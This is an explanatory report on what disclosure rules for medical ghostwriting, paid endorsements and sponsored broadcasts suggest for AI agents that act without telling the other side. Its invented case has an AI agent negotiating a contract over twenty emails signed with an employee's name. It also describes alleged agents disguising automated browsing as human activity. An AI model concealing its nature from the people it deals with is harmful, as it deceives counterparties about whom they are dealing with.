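# What disclosure rules for hidden authorship teach about governing undisclosed AI agent use

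## Hidden authorship and AI agents: terms and background

Hidden authorship is any arrangement in which the audience does not learn who wrote, paid for or directed what it receives. For example, a drug company's writer may draft a medical article that appears under a professor's name, or a seller may pay for a review that reads like a customer's own opinion. For decades, editors and regulators have written rules against such arrangements, and people subject to those rules have found ways around them. This history is now relevant to AI agents, because companies and private individuals can use them to handle correspondence, purchases and negotiations without telling the other side. Lawmakers have begun to decide what the other side should be told.

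### A negotiation by email

In an invented case, a packaging company wants to renew its supply contract with a chain of bakeries. Ruth Keller, a sales manager there, gives an AI agent access to her mailbox and tells it her lowest acceptable price and the terms she would like. Over nine days the agent exchanges about twenty emails with the bakeries' buyer. It answers objections, lowers the price by two per cent in return for a longer contract, and signs every message "Ruth". Keller skims the final draft and the two companies sign. The buyer never learns that an AI wrote the emails.

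The packaging company is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Keller is also the company's agent in the older legal sense, so the "AI" in "AI agent" is needed to distinguish the software from him. The bakery chain is the recipient, the party that deals with the agent or receives its work. The software company that developed the agent and sells it under its own name is the provider. The packaging company is also the deployer, because it uses the system under its own authority and for business. "Provider" and "deployer" are terms from the European Union's AI Act, which also requires telling people when they are dealing with an AI.

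The principal and the deployer are often the same, but not always. If the packaging company had hired a sales agency and the agency had run the AI, the agency would be the deployer and the packaging company would still be the principal. Someone who sends an AI agent to haggle over a used car for the family is a principal but not a deployer, because the EU definition excludes private use. A rule that binds only deployers would not apply to that person.

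The provider's side can also include several companies. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 prominent agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and found that nearly all run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models, so the company selling an agent often did not build the model inside it. When a business assembles its own agent on another company's platform, the agent is a joint product, and neither the business nor the platform company fully controls or sees what the other put in.

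In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks, such as writing to people, buying or negotiating, with limited step-by-step direction. The term has no settled definition. Staufer and colleagues don't define it, but they include a system in their index only if it meets four criteria. The system must make consequential decisions without continuous input from its user. It must pursue a high-level goal, which in practice means using software tools at least three times in a row without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things outside the conversation, and it must handle vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks. Keller's agent would probably meet these criteria. A chatbot that drafted one email for her to correct and send herself would not count as an agent here, even if it wrote every word.

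Other definitions are much wider. In a client alert on US law, the law firm Baker McKenzie cites the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, which defines an "electronic agent" as any automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond to a record without a person's review at that moment. This arguably includes an automatic order confirmation. A disclosure duty that applied this widely would require notices on many emails that deceive nobody.

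Under the same Act, an agreement does not lose its legal force solely because an electronic agent helped make it, provided that the law attributes the agent's action to the party to be bound. Baker McKenzie also describes the doctrine of apparent authority, which applies when a principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that an agent has permission to act. Keller's mailbox and signature would do much to establish that belief as reasonable, so the packaging company very likely could not escape the deal by revealing afterwards that software had negotiated it. Even if the contract is valid, the buyer might complain of having had no chance to ask for Keller in person, send an agent of the bakeries' own, or read the emails differently.

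### Two separate disclosures

AI disclosure means telling the recipient that an AI is acting or did the work. Principal disclosure means telling the recipient who the agent is acting for. The two are easy to confuse because a person who hides one will often want to hide the other.

In Keller's case, the bakeries had principal disclosure from the first message, since the address and the signature both carried the packaging company's name, but they lacked AI disclosure. The reverse would be an email from "an automated purchasing assistant" that asks five packaging companies for their best prices without naming its client. The companies would know they were dealing with an AI but not whether they were about to send their prices to a competitor, which may well be more useful for a sales department to know.

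A real dispute resembles Keller's case. Baker McKenzie describes a lawsuit in which Amazon accused Perplexity, the developer of an AI browser agent, of using customers' accounts while disguising automated activity as human browsing. If the allegations are true, Amazon could see whose account was active but not that software was operating it. The district court granted a preliminary injunction against the agent, but the injunction is on hold pending an appeal.

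Some proposals combine both disclosures. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that agents should identify their purpose and their authorising principal to the websites they visit, and that the websites should disclose how they treat agents. They are concerned with access, because many sites block all automated visitors as "malicious bots", and an agent that can show whom it works for has a better claim to be let in. Disclosure therefore benefits the principal, whereas Keller would gain nothing comparable from adding a line about AI to her emails and might fear a harder negotiation.

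### How widely people use AI agents

In late 2026 AI agents are common in large companies, less common in small ones, and still scarce among visitors to websites. The best recent survey figure comes from the consultancy McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), in which 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue say their organisation is scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%. In *AI adoption in 2026*, the investor Benaich (2026) cautions that these figures are not a count of firms, because in May and June McKinsey asked 1,719 people in 97 countries about their own employers.

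Surveys find higher rates of agent use when they ask looser questions. In a survey by Genpact, which sells AI services to businesses, 79% of respondents had agents in production, but only 20% described their use as broad and consistent across the organisation's functions (EconoTimes, *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, 2026).

The US Census Bureau's headline figure covers AI of every kind, so it is a rough upper limit on agent use among American firms. The Bureau's estimate for late September and early October 2026 was 24.6% of all US businesses, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied. For firms with at least 250 employees, the share averaged 40.7% over six successive surveys, as calculated by the programmer Willison (2026) in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Actual use may be a little higher than these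 figures, because the person who fills in the form does not necessarily know what colleagues like Keller are running in their mailboxes.

Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, counted 9.8 million visitors to websites over 30 days and classed 0.2% of them as AI agents browsing for a person. Simpler bots made up 44%, and without them the agents' share rises to about one in 300. Packer's company sells software for detecting agents, so it has no commercial reason to report a low count, which makes the figure more believable. The figure is still better read as a minimum, because detection software misses agents it doesn't recognise. Staufer and colleagues found that six of their 30 agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Packer's method also doesn't cover email, where Keller's agent did all its work.

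Most agents do not yet do work like Keller's. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of the software tools available to agents, cites Anthropic usage data showing that most agent activity is in software engineering, where the output commonly goes to a colleague or a code repository rather than to an outsider. But the range of uses is widening. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex, which OpenAI originally designed for programming, found that people also use it to draft documents, analyse data and coordinate communication. When YouGov asked Americans which tasks they would let an AI do without human oversight, more chose negotiating the price of a major purchase (28%) than any other task.

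Products already on sale would allow the arrangement in the invented case. Staufer and colleagues describe business platforms whose agents start work when an event such as a new email occurs and finish without human involvement. For 21 of the 30 agents in the index, they found no documented default for disclosing to users or third parties that an AI is acting. They read public documentation and did not test the agents, so some of the 21 may have an undocumented default of disclosing. Business platforms generally leave disclosure to the customer, so the packaging company, and in all likelihood Keller, would decide whether to tell the bakeries.

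None of these surveys counted agents that write to outsiders under an employee's name. The size of that group is unknown.

### Three older regimes

In medical publishing, the hidden person is typically a writer or statistician, often paid by a drug company, and the people who do not know are the journal's editors, its peer reviewers and the doctors who read the article. The main rule-maker is the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). It is not a regulator and cannot compel journals to follow its standards, as the blog Journal Metrics points out, but most serious medical journals adopt them or treat them as a baseline. The ICMJE's *Defining the Role of Authors and Contributors* ties authorship to both credit and responsibility for the published work, and sets criteria for who counts as an author. *Authorship and Authorship Responsibilities*, from the Council of Science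 Editors, says an article should name everyone who meets the criteria for authorship and no one who doesn't. A ghost author did enough work to count as an author but is not named. A guest author, or honorary author, is named despite doing too little to qualify. One paper can easily have both. Keller looks a good deal like a guest author of her own emails, with the AI as the ghost author, though unlike a human ghost author, the AI could not answer for the work if someone found out.

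When an advertisement hides a relationship, the consumer can see who is praising the product but not that the seller pays this person, employs them or sends them free goods. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) regulates such endorsements under the general ban on deceptive commercial practices in section 5 of the FTC Act. Its *Guides Concerning the Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) cover any "material connection", a tie between endorser and seller that could change how much weight the audience gives the endorsement. The Guides are not themselves law. In the 2009 edition, the FTC describes them as its interpretation of section 5 and a basis for voluntary compliance.

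A listener to a broadcast knows which station is on but may not know that a record company, a manufacturer or a political group paid for what it has just aired. The station must announce that someone paid for the material and who it was, a duty called sponsorship identification. Congress wrote the basic duty into the Communications Act of 1934, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) makes the detailed rules and enforces them. The duty falls on the broadcaster, a licence holder whom the regulator can easily find, even when the payer wanted the secrecy.

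The journals' rules concern who did the work, which is close to AI disclosure. The FTC and FCC rules are mostly meant to show the audience whose interest lies behind a message, which is closer to principal disclosure. All three sets of rules were developed to deal with hidden people and hidden money, not with audiences mistaking software for a person, so they are probably a better guide to principal disclosure than to AI disclosure.

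### The parts of a disclosure rule

Any rule of this kind, old or new, has to settle the same points, even if it settles some of them by silence.

- What triggers the duty: for a broadcaster it is payment, and for the packaging company it might be the first email that goes out before any employee has read it.
- Who bears it: Keller, her employer and the provider are all candidates, and they differ in what they know and in how easily a regulator can find them.
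- What the bearer must say: "an AI is writing to you" and "this message comes on behalf of the packaging company" are different statements, and a rule can require either or both.
- Where and when: the FTC holds that online disclosures must be "unavoidable" to be effective, a standard that a sentence at the top of the first email might meet and a clause in the company's website terms would not.
- What record the bearer must keep: here, Keller's instructions and the agent's log of what it sent.
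- Who checks: an editor, a regulator, a competitor with a grievance, or in practice nobody.
- What a breach costs: a journal can retract an article and a regulator can bring a case, while a business partner can simply leave.

One weak part of a disclosure rule can make the other parts ineffective. Suppose the law imposed a clear duty to disclose and a heavy fine, and the bakeries' buyer came to suspect the emails. The proof would be in the agent's log, but the packaging company would not have to keep that log unless the rule required it.

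## Authorship: the rules on medical ghostwriting

Medical editors tightened their authorship rules after several research frauds came to light in the 1980s and 1990s. They wanted a named person to answer for every article, and the rules serve that purpose fairly well. The rules are much less effective when a company does most of an author's work and prefers not to be named as the author.

### Who counts as an author

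The ICMJE sets four criteria, and an author has to meet all of them. Matheson (2016), in *The ICMJE Recommendations and pharmaceutical marketing*, quotes them from the edition of December 2015. An author must have:

1. contributed substantially to the conception or design of the work, or to acquiring, analysing or interpreting the data;
2. drafted the work, or revised it critically for important intellectual content;
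3. given final approval to the version for publication; and
4. agreed to be accountable for all aspects of the work, which includes making sure that someone investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

Someone who meets only some of the criteria belongs in the acknowledgements. By 2016 nearly 2,000 journals had adopted the *Recommendations*, which contain the criteria. The committee keeps revising them and added a section on AI in 2026.

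Suppose a drug company has tested a migraine drug. A company physician designed the trial and a company statistician analysed the results. The company then hired an agency, whose writer drafted the article. The agency sent the draft to a neurology professor who had no part in the trial. The professor changed a few words, approved the text and signed the journal's forms.

| Person | 1. Design or data | 2. Drafting or critical revision | 3. Final approval | 4. Accountability | Where readers find the name |
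|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company physician | Yes | No | No | No | Nowhere |
| Company statistician | Yes | No | No | No | Nowhere |
| Agency writer | No | Yes | No | No | Acknowledgements |
| Professor | No | No | Yes | Yes | Byline |

Nobody in the table meets all four criteria, so the article has no qualifying author. The professor is plainly a guest author. The physician and the statistician are harder to classify. They did the scientific work but never revised or approved the text, so on a literal reading they don't qualify either. The ICMJE partly addressed this in 2013 by adding that people who meet the first criterion "should have the opportunity" to meet the rest. But nobody has to take that opportunity, as Matheson points out, and some companies have kept deserving employees off the byline to make themselves less visible. The committee wrote its criteria to stop people from claiming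 credit they hadn't earned and did not plan for people who had earned credit but didn't want it.

A more careful company could also avoid naming a guest author. If the professor had received the main results and an outline from the agency and had rewritten part of the discussion, the professor could have claimed to have interpreted the data and critically revised the text. The byline would then comply with the rules. The company would still have chosen the subject, owned the data and managed the drafts, and it could have found another professor if this one had refused.

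### How a company's article acquired an author

Most of the detailed evidence on ghostwriting comes from lawsuits in which drug companies had to hand over internal emails. *Ghostwriting in Medical Literature* (2010), a report by Senator Charles Grassley's minority staff on the Senate Finance Committee, draws on many of these documents and on answers from companies, journals and medical schools.

One set of documents concerns Wyeth, which sold Premarin and related hormone products to women in menopause. In 1997 an agency called DesignWrite began a publication programme for these products, partly to "restore confidence" in them. Wyeth later counted 44 review articles that outside academics had authored with the agency's "publication support". In an email of March 1999, a DesignWrite vice president explained the routine to Wyeth:

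1. DesignWrite chooses the journal that best suits the manuscript, to avoid a rejection.
2. DesignWrite analyses the data and writes the manuscript.
3. DesignWrite recruits a well-known expert "to lend his/her name as author" and secures the expert's approval of the content.
4. Wyeth reviews the manuscript and releases it.
5. DesignWrite prepares the text and figures to the journal's guidelines and submits them.
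6. If the journal wants revisions, DesignWrite handles them together with Wyeth and the author.
7. If the journal rejects the manuscript, DesignWrite restyles it for another journal within ten working days.

The expert joins at the third step, after the manuscript has been written. Experts sometimes contributed more than this. When Grassley asked about three articles on hormones and breast cancer, Wyeth replied that the academics had commented on the outlines of two and the first draft of the third. But the published articles thanked the medical writers for "editorial assistance" or "assistance", without disclosing that Wyeth had started the project, paid for it and commented on the drafts. In 2002 a large US trial found that one of Wyeth's combined hormone products raised the risk of breast cancer.

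The other large set of documents concerns rofecoxib, a painkiller that Merck sold as Vioxx until withdrawing it in 2004 because of cardiovascular risks. *Guest Authorship and Ghostwriting in Publications Related to Rofecoxib* (Ross, Hill and colleagues, 2008) analyses the court documents. For clinical trials, Merck employees prepared manuscripts, alone or with an agency, and then recruited academics, who often took first or second place on the byline. For review articles, Merck's marketing staff planned the papers, agencies wrote them, and the recruited academic was often the only named author. Of the 24 trial articles, 22 disclosed Merck's financial support, but only 36 of the 72 review articles disclosed either Merck's sponsorship or a payment to the author.

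In June 1999 the agency Scientific Therapeutics Information (STI) sent Merck a proposal for an article, with an outline, a suggested author and a timetable under which Merck would comment on the first draft before the author received it. Merck told the Senate Finance Committee that it had used STI for four articles on Vioxx. Two of the authors accepted $1,500 each and the other two declined payment. One expert wrote to STI that taking money "for this type of effort" would not be appropriate. The academics mostly gained another publication, which helps with promotion and grants, so a rule based on payments to authors will miss much of the ghostwriting.

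### Why nobody agrees how common it is

Lawyers obtained these documents because they were looking for misconduct, so the documents cannot show how often it occurred across medicine. Researchers have tried to measure its frequency in several ways, and their estimates range from below 10% to above 90%.

The best-known figures come from a survey by Flanagin, Carey and colleagues (1998) of corresponding authors whose articles appeared in six medical journals in 1996. The 809 who answered reported honorary authors on 19% of the articles, ghost authors on 11% and both on 2%. *Transgression in scientific communication* reports that honorary authors were more common on review articles than on research articles.

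Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues repeated the survey for articles from 2008 and received answers about 630 of them. In a 2009 conference abstract, they put honorary authorship at 26% and ghost authorship at 8%, which they did not consider a significant change from 1996. They also found no significant difference in ghost authorship between journals that required authors to describe their contributions and journals that didn't. Grassley's staff took this as evidence that stronger journal policies had achieved little. The final analysis, published in the *BMJ* in 2011, put honorary authorship at 17.6% and ghost authorship at 7.9%. The share of articles with either had fallen significantly, from 29% to 21%, so the staff were probably too pessimistic. However, the comparison is imperfect because the two surveys covered different journals, and one in the later survey, *PLoS Medicine*, did not exist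 in 1996.

Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2007) relied on documents instead. In *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* they compared the protocols of 44 trials, approved by ethics committees in Copenhagen in 1994 and 1995, with the resulting articles. They looked for people who had written the protocol, done the statistics or written the manuscript but were named nowhere in the article. They found such people in 33 trials (75%). Including people named only in the acknowledgements raised the figure to 40 trials (91%). In 31 trials the missing person was a statistician.

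Medical writers have also surveyed one another. *Ghostwriting prevalence among AMWA and EMWA members (2005 to 2014)* explains that their American and European associations define ghostwriting as undisclosed substantial contributions by medical writers, so a writer whom the authors thank is not a ghostwriter. Jacobs and Hamilton (2009) found that, among manuscripts to which respondents had contributed substantially, the share that did not acknowledge the writer fell from 62% in 2005 to 42% in 2008. The figures are high because the surveys cover only manuscripts on which a professional writer worked. The drop is more informative, although writers who still ghostwrite have a reason to ignore a questionnaire from an association that condemns it.

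Much of the spread comes from definitions. Gøtzsche's team counted an unlisted statistician as a ghost author, but the writers' associations do not. The wording of the question also matters. In *Authorship decision-making in the field of orthopedic surgery and sports medicine*, 41.9% of respondents described a co-author on their paper whose tasks did not justify authorship under the guidelines, but only 14.7% of the same respondents thought that paper had an honorary author. Many researchers apparently see nothing wrong with listing the head of department as an author.

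Estimates of ghost authorship also vary with the kind of article. Industry trials have company statisticians and hired writers, which most other papers lack. *And the credit goes to …*, a survey of social scientists, found that about 3% of 1,878 papers had a ghost author by the ICMJE's criteria and about 43% had an honorary one. Low response rates also make surveys less reliable. For *Honorary authorship in high-impact journals in anaesthesia and pain medicine*, Matawlie, Arjun Sharma and colleagues (2021) wrote to 1,051 corresponding authors, and 22% replied.

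Stretton (2014), who worked for a medical communications company, reviewed the literature and found 48 publications with a numerical estimate of how common ghostwriting is. Only 16 contained original data, and their definitions and samples varied so much that she did not combine them. The other 32 repeated figures from elsewhere, sometimes incorrectly. At most, the evidence supports the claim that ghost authors contributed to roughly one in ten articles in leading journals around the turn of the century, by authors' own admission, and to a much larger share of company-run trials if unnamed statisticians count. Most of these data are well over ten years old.

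### Thanking the writer

Authors who thank a medical writer have complied with the rules. Critics and medical writers disagree about whether this is enough, and the dispute goes back at least to a 1995 exchange in *JAMA*, which Matheson quotes. DeBakey and DeBakey argued that writing a medical report is intellectual work, because a careful writer finds the weak thesis or the faulty analysis while writing. They wanted editors to drive ghostwriters out of the profession. Two *JAMA* editors, Flanagin and Rennie, replied that many good scientists need help with writing and should disclose it rather than do without it. The ICMJE sided with Flanagin and Rennie.

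Matheson, who has worked in the industry and knows its practices, thinks this was a mistake. Agency writers may know less medicine than the professor, but they often know more about composing an argument and about which phrases matter commercially, and experts at the company check their drafts. Yet under the ICMJE's rules a named author need only revise the text, and "writing assistance" does not by itself qualify someone for authorship. He argues that none of the named authors therefore need have written the article. The company cannot be an author because the ICMJE recognises only individuals. It can only be credited for "funding" or "support". Some journals print this credit just after the abstract, but the wording still gives the impression that the professor ran the project and the company helped.

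Matheson distinguishes between documenting a fact and communicating it to the reader. A small-print note thanking a writer for editorial assistance documents the writer's involvement, but a doctor who sees a respected professor's name at the head of the article will still take it for the professor's work. Matheson proposes that writers become co-authors, as the journal *Neurology* requires, and that a conspicuous notice at the top identify a company's article as the company's. Grassley's staff similarly found the term "editorial assistance" poorly defined and of no use for learning what the company had done.

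Medical writers reply that acknowledged professional help makes articles better. Gattrell, Hopewell and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Professional medical writing support and the quality of randomised controlled trial reporting*. They checked articles against part of CONSORT, the standard list of what a trial report should contain. Of the 110 articles that acknowledged a medical writer, 39% fully reported at least half of the items, compared with 21% of the 123 that did not. Several of the researchers worked for a company that sells such help, and trials with a budget for writers may be better organised in other ways. The result is still plausible, since professional writers are better than busy clinicians at reporting every item on a list.

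The reply does not really answer Matheson's objection. An article can report every required item and still present a mediocre drug as flatteringly as the data allow. His own evidence is also incomplete, because he analysed the text of the rules and did not test what readers notice. The two sides are close on the narrower point of wording, though. The European writers' association already advised its members in 2005 to have both the writer and whoever paid the writer identified, which discloses considerably more than thanking someone for assistance.

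### Who enforced the rules

Journals enforce authorship rules mainly through forms. When Grassley's staff compared the forms in 2009 and 2010, *JAMA* required authors to certify that they had named everyone who had helped substantially with the writing. The *New England Journal of Medicine* used an ICMJE form that required authors to state whether they or their institution had been paid for preparing the manuscript, but not whether anyone else had. Since Wyeth and Merck paid the agencies, and often paid the authors nothing, an author could complete that form truthfully without mentioning the company. *American Family Physician* covered such payments by asking directly about professional writers, who had paid them, and whether any company had sponsored the article "directly or indirectly".

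Few editors checked the answers. Harold Sox, who edited the *Annals of Internal Medicine*, said in 2008 that editors would ideally phone authors and ask exactly what they had done, but the journal had no policy of doing so routinely. *PLoS Medicine* had an easier test. If anyone other than the authors asked about a manuscript's progress, the editors treated it as a warning sign and contacted the author at once.

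Medical schools could have disciplined their professors. All ten schools that Grassley wrote to said they did not condone ghostwriting, and six had explicitly banned it. The schools relied on their staff to be honest, and seven of the ten told Grassley they had received no allegation of ghostwriting since 2004. In a wider survey of 50 leading academic medical centres, Lacasse and Leo (2010) found only ten with an explicit ban.

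A case at the University of California, San Francisco, helps explain why ghostwriting is seldom reported. In 2008 a researcher complained that a professor there had plagiarised his work. The university found that an industry representative had given the professor a finished paper, which the professor signed after making minimal changes, and that the hired writer had copied the researcher's text. The ghostwriting came to light only because the writer had plagiarised. Ordinarily no one who knows about such an arrangement has a reason to complain, because the company, the writer and the professor are all content with it.

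US prosecutors and regulators had more power over the companies themselves. When a drug company settles allegations of health-care fraud, it often signs a corporate integrity agreement with the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services. The agreement usually lasts five years, and in return the inspector general does not bar the company from selling to public programmes such as Medicare. Several agreements that large drug companies signed from about 2009 covered publications as well as sales. They required the companies to make authors disclose their ties, to plan publications in advance and to audit a sample of them, with daily fines for breaches. These agreements are stronger than a journal's form because they put the duty on the company that pays for the writing and make it keep records. But they bind only companies that have settled allegations, usually over how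 they promoted their drugs, and only until the agreements expire.

Companies also changed their policies under pressure. In 2006 Wyeth began expecting authors to acknowledge its funding and its part in preparing a publication. Pfizer, which bought Wyeth in 2009, supplied standard wording that names the writer, the writer's employer and Pfizer as the funder. It sent prospective authors a letter to sign. If they refused, it referred them to its legal department.

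In *Legal Remedies for Medical Ghostwriting*, Stern and Lemmens (2011) proposed using the threat of lawsuits to deter professors from acting as guest authors. They argued that a guest author who claims credit for another person's article commits fraud, and that injured parties could bring a class action under RICO, the US racketeering statute. They added that a company that relies on ghostwritten articles in court may be committing a fraud on the court. They favored litigation because journals, universities and professional bodies had all failed to impose effective sanctions, and they thought a professor with a reputation to protect would take that threat seriously. Causation would be hard to prove, since a patient would have to show that a doctor prescribed the drug because of the article, and perhaps that the doctor would have decided differently if the article had named its real writer.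 Courts do not appear to have adopted the proposal.

### The glyphosate review

A journal can also retract an article, as one did, very late, with a review of the weedkiller Roundup. *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* published the long review of Roundup and its active ingredient, glyphosate, in April 2000. The pathologist Gary Williams and the toxicologists Robert Kroes and Ian Munro concluded in it that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In the acknowledgements they thanked scientists at Monsanto, the company that developed Roundup, for "significant contributions" to the exposure assessments and for many discussions, but they listed no Monsanto employee in the byline.

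In a 2015 email about a new paper with outside scientists, a Monsanto employee suggested that the company could save money by doing the writing itself, while the outsiders "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". The employee recalled that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review the same way. The email became public in 2017 through a lawsuit over non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, and Fortune's *Monsanto Ghostwrote Cancer Studies of Its Own Weed Killer* (2017) carried Reuters' report of the plaintiffs' claims. A remark made fifteen years later does not establish who wrote which pages, but the employee was describing a routine to colleagues and had no obvious reason to make it up.

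Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) recounts that the review stood for another eight years. New York Medical College, where Williams worked, said in 2017 that it had found "no evidence" that he had broken its policy against ghostwritten papers. In 2018, three other glyphosate papers with Williams among the authors received corrections and an expression of concern over undisclosed ties to Monsanto. The review received neither, and other writers kept citing it without mentioning the emails.

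Two scholars, Alexander Kaurov and the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, traced those citations and found that the review was among the 0.1% most cited papers on glyphosate. The citation database Web of Science lists 614 citations. Oreskes counted more than 800 academic papers citing the review, along with dozens of government documents and several Wikipedia articles, according to ScienceAlert. Defenders of the review put the total above 1,200. The totals probably differ because the counts include different sources.

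In July 2025 Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract the review. They told the Science Media Centre they found it concerning that they were the first to ask (*Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*). Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's two editors-in-chief, told Retraction Watch that he had received no earlier complaint and that the journal could have acted in 2017. The investigation took a month, but eight years passed before it began because everyone who knew of the emails left it to someone else to write to the editor.

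The retraction notice appeared in late November 2025. Van den Berg's main reason was that Monsanto employees had apparently co-written the article without being credited as authors. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2026) quotes further reasons from the notice: Monsanto may have paid the authors without their disclosing it, and no one could tell which parts the company's employees had written or how much they had shaped the conclusions. Van den Berg also criticised the authors for relying on Monsanto's unpublished studies when other studies existed. He took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, answered that the acknowledgements had covered Monsanto's role. The acknowledgements disclosed that Monsanto's scientists had helped, but not that they had written any of the text.

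Regulators have played down the retraction's consequences. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) said that its updated assessment of glyphosate would not rely on the retracted article, according to The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* (2025). AgFunderNews' *Landmark glyphosate paper retracted in random reckoning for a scientific relic* reports that the European Food Safety Authority had described the disputed review papers as two of about 700 references in its own assessment. Researchers still disagree about whether glyphosate is safe. PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026) reports that the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015, while others maintain that it is safe when used as instructed.

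In July 2026, 66 researchers called for the journal to reinstate the review. Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Retraction of the landmark glyphosate safety publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, argue that van den Berg identified no scientific flaw and no proven fraud. They write that the missing studies belonged to Monsanto's competitors, so Monsanto could not have supplied them, and that Williams, Kroes and Munro had disclosed this. Later reviewers who had access to those studies reached similar conclusions. Borgert and colleagues say that retracting a paper without a scientific flaw is censorship and will discourage academics from working with industry.

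This is a serious argument if a paper consists only of its data and reasoning, which anyone can check. It is weaker for a review article. Whoever writes a review decides which studies deserve weight, and readers rely on that judgement partly because of who made it. Readers in 2000 believed that three independent scientists had weighed the evidence on Roundup. If Monsanto's employees did much of the weighing, the article misled readers about whose judgement they were relying on, even if every number in it was right.

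The signatories are not all disinterested either. Christopher Borgert, who organised the call, has worked for Monsanto and Bayer (Undark, 2026). He told Undark that academics also have a conflict of interest, because the system rewards them for finding harm. Another signatory, Helmut Greim, is lead author of a 2015 review that the group cites in support of the retracted one. The publisher Taylor & Francis is now investigating that review and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland, according to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026). Both papers appeared in *Critical Reviews in Toxicology*, whose current editor-in-chief and his predecessor also signed. Van den Berg has said he will not reverse the retraction.

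The evidence on the two further papers is mixed. The Monsanto employee's 2015 email mentions Greim, Kier and Kirkland as possible names for the planned paper, but this does not show that anyone ghostwrote the paper Kier and Kirkland had already published. Kirkland denies that anyone did, and points out that he and Kier claimed sole responsibility for the writing. Greim's review listed a Monsanto employee as a co-author, so any complaint about it has to concern how large a part the company played. In late June 2026, however, *Mother Jones* published details of an internal EPA memo. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists' summary, *EPA Relied on Roundup Study After Learning Monsanto Was a “Ghost Writer”* (2026), the agency had known for nearly a decade that Monsanto had ghostwritten the 2013 paper, and kept relying on it without telling the public. Taylor & Francis says it will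 give no details until it finishes its inquiry.

### Design features of the authorship rules

The high threshold for authorship keeps out people who want credit without having done the work, but a company can also use it to hide its own people's involvement by making sure that none of them quite meets it. A disclosure duty that applies only to "substantial" involvement can be evaded in the same way.

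The named author has the duty to disclose. Editors chose the author because they deal with authors, but the company knows far more about how the manuscript was produced, and the professor in San Francisco did not know that his text was stolen. Of the measures here, only the corporate integrity agreements place an enforceable duty on the company.

Authors may also word the disclosure themselves. "Editorial assistance" can mean correcting the commas or writing the whole article, so readers learn almost nothing from it. Pfizer's fixed sentence is better because authors cannot soften it, but it still appears in the acknowledgements, which few doctors will read before forming an opinion of the article.

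No one has to keep a record of who drafted what. Almost everything outsiders know about ghostwriting at Wyeth, Merck and Monsanto comes from emails that survived by chance and that courts later released. Hardly anyone looks for breaches, and any penalty applies to an article that has already had its effect.

The best feature of the rules is the one their founders cared about, that a person has agreed to answer for the work. But even this accountability weakens over time. When van den Berg investigated the Roundup review in 2025, Kroes and Munro had been dead for more than a decade, and Williams did not reply to him.

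## Material connection: the rules on paid endorsements

Medical journals put the duty to disclose on the named author, but American advertising law spreads it more widely. If a hotel pays a guest to praise it online and readers don't find out, the hotel, the guest and any agency between them may all have broken the law. The principle has changed little since 1980. The law has mostly had no penalty for a first offence, and available counts suggest that people break it and similar European rules most of the time.

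### Why silence can deceive

Section 5 of the FTC Act does not define a deceptive practice. The FTC (1983) set out its definition in a letter to Congress and still relies on it. A practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. A statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead consumers. The FTC doesn't have to show that it actually misled anyone.
2. It would mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably. When a seller aims at a particular group, such as terminally ill patients, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would respond.
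3. It is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what consumers choose or do.

A hidden payment is a kind of omission, and sellers may omit many facts, including ones that would help the buyer, unless the omission makes a claim misleading or leaves buyers with a reasonable but false expectation. A traveller who writes that a hotel was the best of her trip gives readers the impression that she has nothing to gain by saying so. If the hotel gave her the room free, that impression is false, and readers would probably discount her praise if they knew.

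The FTC treats materiality and injury as the same thing, because consumers are worse off if they would have chosen differently without the deception. So it doesn't need to prove that the hotel was bad. The traveller's endorsement can deceive even if she loved her stay and described it accurately. Defenders of the glyphosate review stress that nobody has identified a scientific flaw in it, but the equivalent argument would be a weak defence under the FTC's rules.

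The FTC reasoned this way about disguised advertisements long before there were influencers. Its *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2016) describes a 1960s newspaper column that advertised local restaurants but read like a feature article, with the chef's name and the price of a meal. The FTC wanted the word "ADVERTISEMENT" in clear type close to the column. But it accepted that a label cannot cure every deception, because an advertisement may copy a news article so exactly that the caption becomes meaningless.

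### The test and its revisions

The Endorsement Guides apply this reasoning to people who praise products. Under the current wording (FTC, 2025), a connection between endorser and seller needs a clear and conspicuous disclosure if it "might materially affect the weight or credibility of the endorsement" and is "not reasonably expected by the audience".

A material connection can be a payment, a free product, a family tie or the chance of winning a prize. In one of the FTC's examples, a restaurant posts a sign saying that an advertiser will interview customers about a new burger for television. Diners who saw the sign might praise the burger to get on screen, so the advertiser has to tell viewers that the diners knew about the filming.

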